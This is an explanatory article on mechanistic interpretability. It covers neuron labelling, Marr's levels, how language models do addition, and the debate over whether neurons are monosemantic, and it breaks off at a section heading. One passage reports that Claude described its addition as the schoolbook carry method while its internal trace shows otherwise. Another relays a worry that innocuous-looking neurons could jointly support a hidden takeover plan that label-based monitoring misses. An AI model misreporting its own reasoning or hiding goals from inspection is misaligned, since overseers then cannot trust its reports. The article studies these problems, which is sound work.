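# Natural kinds, modularity and explanation in the interpretation of neural networks

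## What is being interpreted, and the ideas borrowed from cognitive science

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside an artificial neural network between its input and its output. The network may be a language model, which takes in text and predicts what comes next, or an image classifier, which takes in a picture and returns a label. Both consist of numbers, often billions of them. Researchers try to work out which of these numbers represent something, which belong together, and how they produce the network's behaviour. Much of their vocabulary (representation, module, mechanism, level of analysis) comes from cognitive science and related philosophy.

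Interpretability researchers borrow from cognitive science because of how neural networks are made. An engineer who writes an ordinary program names its variables and can say what each one is for. With a neural network, people choose the layout, the data and a training procedure, which then adjusts the network's numbers little by little until the outputs improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares trained networks to living organisms, whose intricate mechanisms evolved through simple principles. Anyone who opens a trained network can read every number in it, but the numbers have no labels. Biologists face a similar problem with the tiny worm *C. elegans*. They have its complete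 wiring diagram, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that the diagram alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

### Neurons, activations, directions and subspaces

A neuron is a single computing unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set during training, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. With weights 3 and −1, the inputs 2 and 1 give 6 − 1 = 5, which the rule leaves unchanged. The inputs 1 and 4 give 3 − 4 = −1, which the rule turns into 0. The final number is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and the list of numbers a layer puts out is also called an activation.

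Take an invented layer of only two neurons, and feed the network four scraps of text.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 | Neuron 2 − neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite English | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rude English | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Polite French | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Rude French | 5 | 3 | 8 | −2 |

Neuron 1 has the value 3 for both rude English and polite French, so its value alone is often not enough to identify either the language or the politeness of a text. The same is true of neuron 2. But the sum of the two values is 4 for English and 8 for French, regardless of politeness, and neuron 2 minus neuron 1 is 2 for polite text and −2 for rude text in both languages. A fixed set of weights like this is called a direction. The weights (1, 1) give the language and the weights (−1, 1) give the politeness. The name comes from geometry. If each text is plotted as a point,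 with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis, the French texts lie further along one diagonal and the polite texts lie further along the other. A single neuron is also a direction, with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1).

Researchers can also use directions to change a network's activity. Adding 2 to both neurons moves polite English, at (1, 3), to the position of polite French, at (3, 5). Setting both neurons to their average changes (1, 3) to (2, 2). The sum is still 4, so the language is preserved, but the difference is now 0, so the politeness is removed. Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network's activity in this way to see what changes in the output.

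A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions. In a two-neuron layer, any two different directions span the whole space, so the idea of a subspace isn't useful there. Real networks are much wider. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, passes a list of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, and each of its layers has 16,384 neurons. Two directions in that 4,096-dimensional space span a plane, and a researcher can examine the network's activity on that plane alone. Sometimes the activity looks like a circle, as in the case of addition below.

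Whether a single neuron deserves more attention than any other direction depends on where in the network it is, as Barez and colleagues explain. Individual neurons are special where a rule such as "replace anything below zero with zero" acts on each one separately. The residual stream, by contrast, is a list of numbers that runs from layer to layer, a running total to which every layer adds its output. No operation singles out its individual positions, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system and keep the same computation. It is therefore doubtful whether it makes sense to ask what position 2,017 in the stream stands for.

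### What represents and what it represents

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, the internal item that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. In the invented layer, the direction with weights (1, 1) is the vehicle and the language of the text is its content. On a road map, the ink lines are vehicles and the roads are their content.

Interpretability researchers have used the word "feature" both for properties of the input and for things inside the network. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a post called *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In their 2020 paper on circuits in image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. They also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and heads are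 parts of dogs. Two years later, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties of the picture, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but they also called curve detectors a feature.

This ambiguity in "feature" becomes a problem when someone asks how many features a model has, or whether two models share one. Two image classifiers may both respond to curves, and so share a content, even though their vehicles have nothing in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) therefore separates two lines of research. One concerns contents, such as whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only which words tend to occur near each other. The other concerns vehicles, such as whether a single neuron or a direction across many neurons carries a given content. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle, the item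 inside the network, and "content" means what it represents.

The question of what determines a vehicle's content is old and unsettled. If something in a network or a brain is active when a cat is in view, it might represent cats or cat-shaped things. Under the practical standard that Barez and colleagues use, a feature's activation must both predict the presence of its content and causally affect behaviour that involves that content. In the invented layer, a sum of 8 for every French text would meet the predictive requirement. To test the causal requirement, a researcher would push the sum from 4 to 8 on an English text and see whether the model continued in French. Activations can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Researchers often train a simple readout, called a probe, to recover some content from a layer's activations, and a probe can succeed even when the network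 doesn't use that information.

### Kinds, modules and mechanisms

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects real structure and supports generalisation, rather than merely suiting the person who made it. Gold is the textbook example, because the melting point of one pure sample tells us the melting point of the others. Things bought on a Tuesday also form a well-defined group, but nothing learned about one of them carries over to the next. Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, but whether findings generalise in this way is enough of a test to start with. Interpretability researchers rely on the idea when they speak of a network's "true" features, or of carving a network at its joints, an image that goes back to Plato. Williams and colleagues object that the image implies there is a single correct way to divide a network, whatever one wants to explain. They would rather judge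 a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

A module is a part of a system that does one kind of work and can be disabled with little effect on other work. A car's radio is a module in this sense, but its battery is not, because the lights and starter fail when the battery does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a stricter account, which has dominated the debate about modules in the mind. Much of the evidence for modules in the brain comes from patients who lose one ability after an injury and keep the rest. In a neural network, researchers can disable a part on purpose, which is called ablation, then restore it and try another.

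A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by its parts, what they do, and how they are organised. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticise many studies for stopping at the parts. These studies identify neurons or layers whose removal impairs some behaviour, but not what operations they perform or in what order. This omission has practical consequences. Researchers had located the layers of a GPT model that carry factual information, but intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Similarly, neuroscientists long knew which brain circuits are involved in speech, but they came to understand what each structure contributes only after someone proposed a sequence of computational steps for the structures to carry out.

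### Three levels, and a model that adds

The best-known scheme for keeping such questions apart comes from David Marr, who studied vision, and whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. Marr described an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, by what procedure it does so, and in what physical form the procedure exists. The usual names are the computational, the algorithmic and the implementation level. (An earlier working paper by Marr, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, has four levels, with the choice of mechanism split off from the hardware, so nothing sacred attaches to the number three.)

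*Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes from Edinburgh, summarises Marr's own example of a cash register in three lines. At the computational level the register does addition, because addition follows the rules a bill should follow. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and a refund should cancel a purchase. At the algorithmic level the register adds the last digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. At the implementation level it consists of wires and transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A register could work in binary or Roman numerals and print the same bill, and the decimal procedure could run on cogs instead of transistors.

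Language models also add, and researchers have now described addition in one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, at all three levels in some detail. Llama-3.1-8B is a fairly small model from Meta whose weights anybody can download. Most of this work comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026).

Given two numbers from 1 to 100 and an equals sign, the model returns their sum and is right 95% of the time. Addition is useful to a text predictor because training rewards correct guesses about the next word, and a surprising amount of text contains sums that aren't written out. Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The feature was also active in the middle of a journal citation. The journal had begun publishing just after 1959 and the volume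 number was 36, so the year to be predicted was 1959 + 36, or 1995.

Llama represents each number as a set of positions on circles, each in its own small subspace. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle of period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles on every circle at once, which is very different from how a cash register adds. On the circle of period 10, 6 sits at 216° and 8 at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where much of the work was done, goes through the same sum on the other circles, where it becomes 0 + 0 = 0 for period 2 and 1 + 3 = 4 for period 5.

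The small circles help the model tell neighbouring numbers apart. A position on the circle of period 100 already identifies any number below 100, but neighbours there are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise would blur 17 into 16 or 18. On the circle of period 2, they are 180° apart. When Feucht and colleagues ablated just the two neurons for the period-2 circle, the model's probability shifted from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the opposite parity.

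Llama uses the same machinery to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Feucht and colleagues found that it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. They had reason to expect it to move six places round a circle instead, because Llama represents the months themselves on a circle of twelve. To test their account, they recorded the activity in the relevant subspace while the model processed "6+8=" and wrote it into the model while it processed a different question about months. The model then answered February about as often as the unmodified model answers such questions correctly. In the other direction, activity from the August question made the model answer 14 to an ordinary addition prompt. This reverse transfer worked in over 60% of cases, including those in which the answer was exactly 100 too high. The model also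 distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although it later converts both to September.

At the implementation level, the sum depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Ablating those 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors in the second case came on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the search missed some neurons that serve the larger circles. A network's neurons and weights are numbers that would be the same on any make of chip, so interpretability researchers usually take "physical form" at this level to mean neurons and weights, not silicon.

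The account has gaps. To make the model reach a different sum by moving its position on the circles, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else. They left the question of how the model gets from 14 to February for later work.

Other models may or may not add numbers in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe GPT-J's representation of numbers as a helix made up of circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the answer from the helices of the two inputs, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into a word. They suspect that the building step uses the identity cos(a+b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate it in the network. In Claude 3.5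 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, "near 92", and the other finds its exact last digit, 5, using something like a memorised table of one-digit sums. Together they give 95. The last-digit path carries the same information as a circle of period 10, so the two accounts may be more similar than they sound. However, the teams used different methods, and Lindsey and colleagues report that theirs gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

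They also asked Claude how it had done the addition. It described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method taught at school. That is a claim at the algorithmic level, and the trace contradicts it. Correct answers are no better a guide to procedure than such self-descriptions, since every procedure that adds correctly gives the same answers. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, warn more generally that there may be many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality behind a competent performance, and that several combinations of them would have been enough to produce it. They conclude that it is risky to infer a single underlying ability from the performance.

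### Four claims

Interpretability papers make four sorts of claim again and again, and the work on addition contains an instance of each.

A claim that a neuron means X can fit every example its author examined and still be wrong about the next one. Feucht and colleagues call one of their 28 neurons, number 1712, an "even neuron". They report that it fires only when both numbers being added are even, so "the sum is even" is too broad a description of what it means, since 3 + 5 is also even.

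*This feature is real.* Kantamneni and Tegmark found their helix in Llama-3.1-8B too, and fitted it with four circles and a line. Feucht and colleagues count six circles in the same model. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they chose the period of 100 partly because people count in tens. The question about natural kinds, applied to a vehicle, is whether one of these is the way the network itself divides up numbers or both are convenient summaries of something that has no preferred division.

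*This network has modules.* Goodfire calls the 28 neurons an "addition module". The fall from 95% to 24% shows that addition depends on them. To count as a module in the sense given above, they must also be unnecessary for other tasks, so the model should still write grammatical French, for example, without them. Testing this requires separate measurements on those other tasks, and the result can depend on which tasks are chosen.

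Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all represent numbers as helices and all use the helix that represents the answer, but that this helix matters less to the output in Llama than in the other two. Models can agree in the content they represent but differ in the vehicle that carries it, or share a vehicle but use it differently. A single score of similarity between two networks may not distinguish these cases.

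## Testing whether a neuron stands for one thing

Llama's neuron 1712 fires only when both numbers in a sum are even. This is easy to check for numbers from 1 to 100, because a researcher can run all 10,000 sums. Most labels can't be tested so completely. Nobody can show a network every picture of a cat, or of everything else, so a claim that a neuron stands for cats depends on a sample and on a decision about what would count as evidence against it. Neuroscientists have argued about such claims since the 1960s, mostly using an imaginary cell as their example.

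### The grandmother cell

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that is active only when you see your grandmother. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the name to a joke in a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. In the joke, a fictional surgeon removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost every association with his own. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells. In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a similar kind of cell.

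On the rival view, the brain uses distributed codes, in which many cells each respond to many things and only the overall pattern identifies your grandmother. The invented layer of two neurons had a distributed code, since you could tell the language of a text from their sum but not from either neuron alone. A sparse code lies in between, with only a few cells active for any one thing, but each of those cells also helps to represent other things.

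In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues seemed to have found grandmother cells. They recorded from single neurons in people and found some that responded to many different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and others that responded to pictures of Halle Berry. The team thought a sparse code fitted the results better, and said so in the title of one of its papers. Cells that responded to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted beside her in *Friends*. But a cell that responded to Bill Clinton did not respond to other American presidents, and when people looked at a picture partway between Clinton and George Bush, activity depended on which man they reported seeing. Barwich faults later defenders of grandmother cells for adjusting the definition whenever a new observation didn't fit it. It was never clear whether the cell was supposed to represent a person's own grandmother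 or any grandmother.

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, grant that such cells exist and ask whether they do anything. Their main evidence comes from monkeys that had learned to tell about 200 pictures of trees from about 200 pictures of other things, including flowers and ferns. Rufin Vogels recorded from 219 neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. Thomas, Vogels and a colleague then trained a program to tell from the recordings whether a monkey had seen a tree, and it was right 83% of the time. Fifty-seven of the neurons responded only to trees or only to non-trees, and leaving them out made no significant difference to the program's accuracy. Leaving out 49 others, which responded to both categories but more to one, made it much less accurate.

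The explanation seems to be that the selective neurons respond to too few pictures. None responded to every picture in its favoured category, and on average they responded to a much smaller share of the pictures than the other neurons did. A neuron that fires for only a few trees is an excellent sign of a tree when it fires, but it doesn't help with the other pictures. Forty-nine neurons with a mild preference each provide a little information about every picture, which adds up across the group.

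However, the researchers removed the selective neurons from the recorded data, not from the monkey's brain. Their result shows that someone reading the recordings doesn't need those neurons, but whether the monkey needs them depends on the wiring. Thomas and French sketch three possibilities. Grandmother cells could respond during recognition but drive nothing. They could be a bottleneck between recognition and behaviour, in which case losing a few would leave you unable to recognise your grandmother but still able to recognise everyone else. Or they could feed into behaviour alongside many other neurons that carry the same information, so that losing them would have little effect. Thomas and French favour this last arrangement, partly because a review of 79 patients with selective losses of recognition found nobody who had lost just one familiar thing. That argument is weaker than it looks,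 because defenders of grandmother cells allow that several cells may stand for one person, and if those cells are scattered among others, a stroke would not damage only them.

Researchers can pick out individual neurons in an artificial network, and some have started to look there for grandmother cells, neurons that each respond to a single concept. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for them in a network that works on tables of data, measuring how strongly and how exclusively each neuron responds to one concept. The paper also cautions against expecting too much, because a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each.

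### What the claim requires

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben turned the dispute into a test in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He argues that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. The first is coactivation, which means that the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept. The second is functional role, which means that removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. This is close to the practical standard of Barez and colleagues. A dead-end grandmother cell would meet the first condition but fail the second.

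Freiesleben applied the test to the literature on image classifiers and concluded that networks probably do not represent human concepts in single units. The most systematic study then available, by David Bau and colleagues in 2017, compared the region of a picture where a unit was most active with the region people had outlined as, say, an airplane. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. Two regions of 100 squares each that share 46 squares score 46/154, or 30%, and none of the best example units in the study scored higher. The pass mark was only 4%, which two such regions reach by sharing eight squares. In one network, as many as 37 units passed for "airplane". On functional role, a follow-up study found that ablating units lowered performance on the relevant class by around 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

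Small effects like these are ambiguous. If 37 units respond to airplanes, the other 36 can compensate for the loss of any one of them, as in Thomas and French's preferred wiring. So a weak effect from ablating one neuron shows that the network does not depend on that neuron, but not that the neuron plays no part. Freiesleben suspects that even removing all 37 would do little harm, which would be easy to test.

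### Five ways to check a label

Researchers usually begin labelling a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They search for these in a large collection of texts or pictures or, with an image classifier, generate them by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the activation is as high as possible. Freiesleben gives several reasons for caution. The generated pictures vary greatly with the starting point and the random seed, and for one unit they seemed to contain cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. People also tend to find the concepts they are looking for, and a picture's resemblance to a cat doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron to recognise cats.

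One remedy is to sample the whole range of activations, including the weak ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the effect of doing this. They scored each neuron by how well the passages that activate it can be told apart from passages that activate something else. With only the strongest passages, neurons scored about as well as the features of a transcoder, a second network that imitates a layer using features that are mostly inactive. When they sampled from the full range, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder's. A neuron that looks monosemantic in its strongest activations can therefore look polysemantic once weaker ones are included.

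Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case where coactivation misleads. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they looked for the neuron that best separated texts with the phrase from texts without it. These neurons had an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the passage that activated each neuron most almost never contained the phrase. The neurons were responding to something broader that happened to occur with the phrase. For transcoder features, the top passage contained the phrase 75.6% of the time.

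Ablation tests the functional role of neurons, and it is more informative when researchers first remove the neurons to see what fails and then remove everything else to see what survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did both for grammatical agreement in Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher score than "do". They measured the difference between the two scores, and ablated neurons by setting them to their average values.

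Suppose, with invented figures, that the preference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron ablated, so the neurons account for 4 points. If a chosen set of neurons, with all the others ablated, brings the preference to 4.8, it supplies 3.8 of the 4 points, or 95%. If ablating only the chosen set leaves a preference of 1.2, the remaining neurons supply 0.2 of the 4 points, or 5%. Arora and colleagues came close to a perfect result on both measures with about 200 neurons, in a model with more than 450,000. This is strong evidence that the group has a functional role, but it doesn't meet Freiesleben's demand for a single unit, and 200 neurons is a small number only relative to the size of the model.

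A written description of a neuron can be tested by using it to predict the neuron's activity. Someone who has never seen the neuron receives only its label and predicts which new inputs will activate it, and how strongly. How well this tests the label depends on the inputs. If the label is "cat faces", photographs of foxes and small dogs, which resemble cats, test it far better than photographs of bridges.

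The last check is a comparison with random directions. People can find a theme in almost any set of examples, so a researcher should repeat the whole procedure on random mixtures of neurons and see whether the labels for those do just as well. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's coordinate system, so that each new "unit" was a blend of old ones, the units matched human concepts less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder's features don't have to use the same directions as the neurons, and in a space with thousands of dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Yet in the late layers of many models they studied, about half of all feature activity came from features that lined up closely with one neuron. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, the share was close to zero. These results make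 neurons much better candidates for natural units late in a network than early in it.

### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Its neuron 4e:55 became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron after Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as one in 2020. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their description of the neuron as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

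In October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, withdrew that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers had misread the main evidence for polysemantic neurons, including his own. He had seen the grid of images for this neuron hundreds of times but had never spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common. When he did, he found a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen from an angle.

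The new label makes predictions that "cats or cars" does not. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train, and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. The cases where the neuron doesn't fire matter most, because a dobermann is much more like a cat than a pool table is, so a neuron for animal faces should have fired for it.

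That is good evidence that the neuron responds to V shapes, but it is less clear that it responds to nothing else. Cat legs do not obviously form a V, and Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. To test whether the V shape explains the whole response, one could compare the neuron's response to a cat's face with its response to a plain V of the same size and contrast. If the response to the cat is clearly stronger, the neuron also responds to something else about cats. None of these examples is evidence about the neuron's functional role. To test that, a researcher would ablate the neuron and see whether the classifier gets worse at cats, at cars or at pointed things in general.

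Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or shape across different kinds of object. Based on these, he suggests trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. This is useful because people usually label images with nouns, and there is no particular reason for a network's middle layers to sort the world that way.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that drew most attention to the essay concern language models.

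| Share of units | Model | Units examined | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | Interpretable by the most generous measure of an automated project |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| Roughly 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

For Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata classifies another 7% or so of poles as having two related jobs and 2–4% as not yet understood. In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and its reception, thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The two GPT-2 XL figures at least share a model, and a random sample of 500 gives a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But the tools and the criterion both changed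 between them. The 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, had one language model write descriptions and scored them by how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from them. A neuron with a clear job would fail if its description was clumsy. The newer criterion, "one main meaning", judges the neuron itself and allows minor meanings that would have lowered its score in 2023.

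The Qwen figure also uses a different unit. In most recent language models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth version of the rule that replaces negatives with zero, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts these two poles separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski do the same, and show that the poles respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input, so the two can have quite different contents. A neuron whose poles each have their own clear meaning therefore counts as two successes for Cammarata, though it would fail a strict reading of "one neuron, one meaning".

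Cammarata acknowledges that the number is rough and depends on the threshold for counting weak activations, the layer, and what one regards as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds more weakly to sea voyages and steam engines, and whether that counts as one thing or three is partly a matter of taste. He would have left the number out, but early readers felt lost without one.

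### Why unrelated things might share a neuron

Until recently, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. On that account, features that share a neuron need have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. Cammarata thinks most cases have a different cause, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something closely related, and then something closely related to that. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". The letters and the phrase would seem unrelated to someone who examined the neuron only after training, but following it through training would show how each step led to the next.

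On this view, the apparent muddle comes partly from the observer. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. An automated tool reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it analyzed only the text before each activation, and so missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

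He also has evidence from training. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of space forced networks to pack unrelated things together, the smallest versions should have done so most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, which larger versions divided among several neurons for particular kinds of car.

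This experiment is the best argument in the essay, though it concerns an image classifier, and the same person proposed the theory and judged the neurons. The idea of gradual growth also needs a limit, because a long enough chain of small steps can connect any two things, as in the puzzle that turns "cat" into "dog" one letter at a time. Researchers could test recursive generalization by saving copies of a network throughout training and asking people who do not know the true history to tell real sequences of a neuron's contents from shuffled ones. If they could not, Cammarata's description of the messiest neurons as having grown into "reasonable, adjacent territory" would mean little.

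### Goodfire's larger test

The essay was, by its own description, a working hypothesis. The systematic evidence came on 10 November 2026, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set out three results beforehand that would count against neurons as units: neurons rarely had an identifiable role, no short description could cover what activated them most, or descriptions were too vague to predict when they fire.

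The model sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%. So it is fair to judge a neuron mainly by its strong activations, at least for ordinary text.

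Next they tested how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons made it fire on each occasion and which later parts of the network used its output, rather than comparing the texts that activate it. They then grouped the occasions by these causes and effects, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose causal effect far outweighed the others. Some had several, and the paper accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

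Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. In the second test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these estimates. The estimates undid 73% as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible estimates would have. In the third test, new text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

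The repair result comes closest to what Freiesleben asked for, because it ties the description to the neuron's effect on the output. There is only one test for coactivation and functional role combined.

### Do the labels fit too easily?

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The underlying worry, which Barwich also had about grandmother cells, is that with enough freedom over what counts as one concept, anyone can find a label that covers everything a neuron does.

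A useful label must exclude some things, and the V shape correctly excludes the dobermann and the snail. The 95% result is weaker evidence because random text is an easy contrast. Even a vague label such as "travel" would separate passages about the *Titanic* from most of it. A judge with that accuracy would also be wrong about most of the passages it flagged if the neuron rarely fired strongly. If the neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge errs 5% of the time in both directions, the judge would flag about 50 of those passages wrongly and one rightly. The artificially written texts are stronger evidence, since a writer who had only a vague label would not know what to write. Modes also help, because the researchers count them from causes and effects before anyone chooses a word for them.

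In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. They found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic by its inputs, which include a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. An existing automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

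Their result answers part of Nanda's complaint, but it relies on a test that is easier to pass. A neuron adds the same list of numbers every time it fires, only scaled or reversed in sign, so its output is always somewhat consistent. They still had to find out whether that list pushes towards related words, and mostly it does. Someone who wants to use the neuron as a detector, for instance to raise an alarm when a model is processing information about passwords, still has to account for the neuron also firing on the Gospels.

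The 90% figure still needs an outside check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labelling study for that purpose.

### What the labels leave out

According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. The article's example is a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world.

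The evidence so far does little to remove this worry. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so a behaviour that appears once in a million passages could vanish or change completely without moving the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons are most polysemantic when they activate weakly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) makes the related point that what a neuron appears to mean depends on the prompts researchers try, but one of the original aims of this research was to anticipate what models would do in situations nobody had tried.

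Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because someone could name every neuron without being able to explain the model's behavior, just as someone could name every part of an engine without knowing why it stalls. According to the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, which was fair in October but is too harsh for the November paper.

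How much work remains depends partly on how many neurons matter at once, which inneratom-ai measured in 23 open models. For each model, they looked for the smallest share of neurons that would keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. They also found that Goodfire's count had left out one block of neurons that is active for every token. Including that block raises the share of active neurons that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs to stay within the same limit from 7.8% to about 12%.

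Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons, but they had chosen a behaviour in advance and looked for the neurons behind it. The worry about pointed objects and socks is that neurons with harmless-looking labels could together produce a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. To find such a behaviour from the labels, a researcher studying the largest Gemma 3 would have to combine some 286,000 of them at each token, even if every label were perfect.

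## Separating features that share neurons

Before Cammarata's essay, most interpretability researchers expected to find superposition in much of what a network represents. Features in superposition share neurons, so labelling the neurons more carefully will not separate them. Under the right conditions, however, it is possible to store three things in two numbers and get all three back.

### Three features in two neurons

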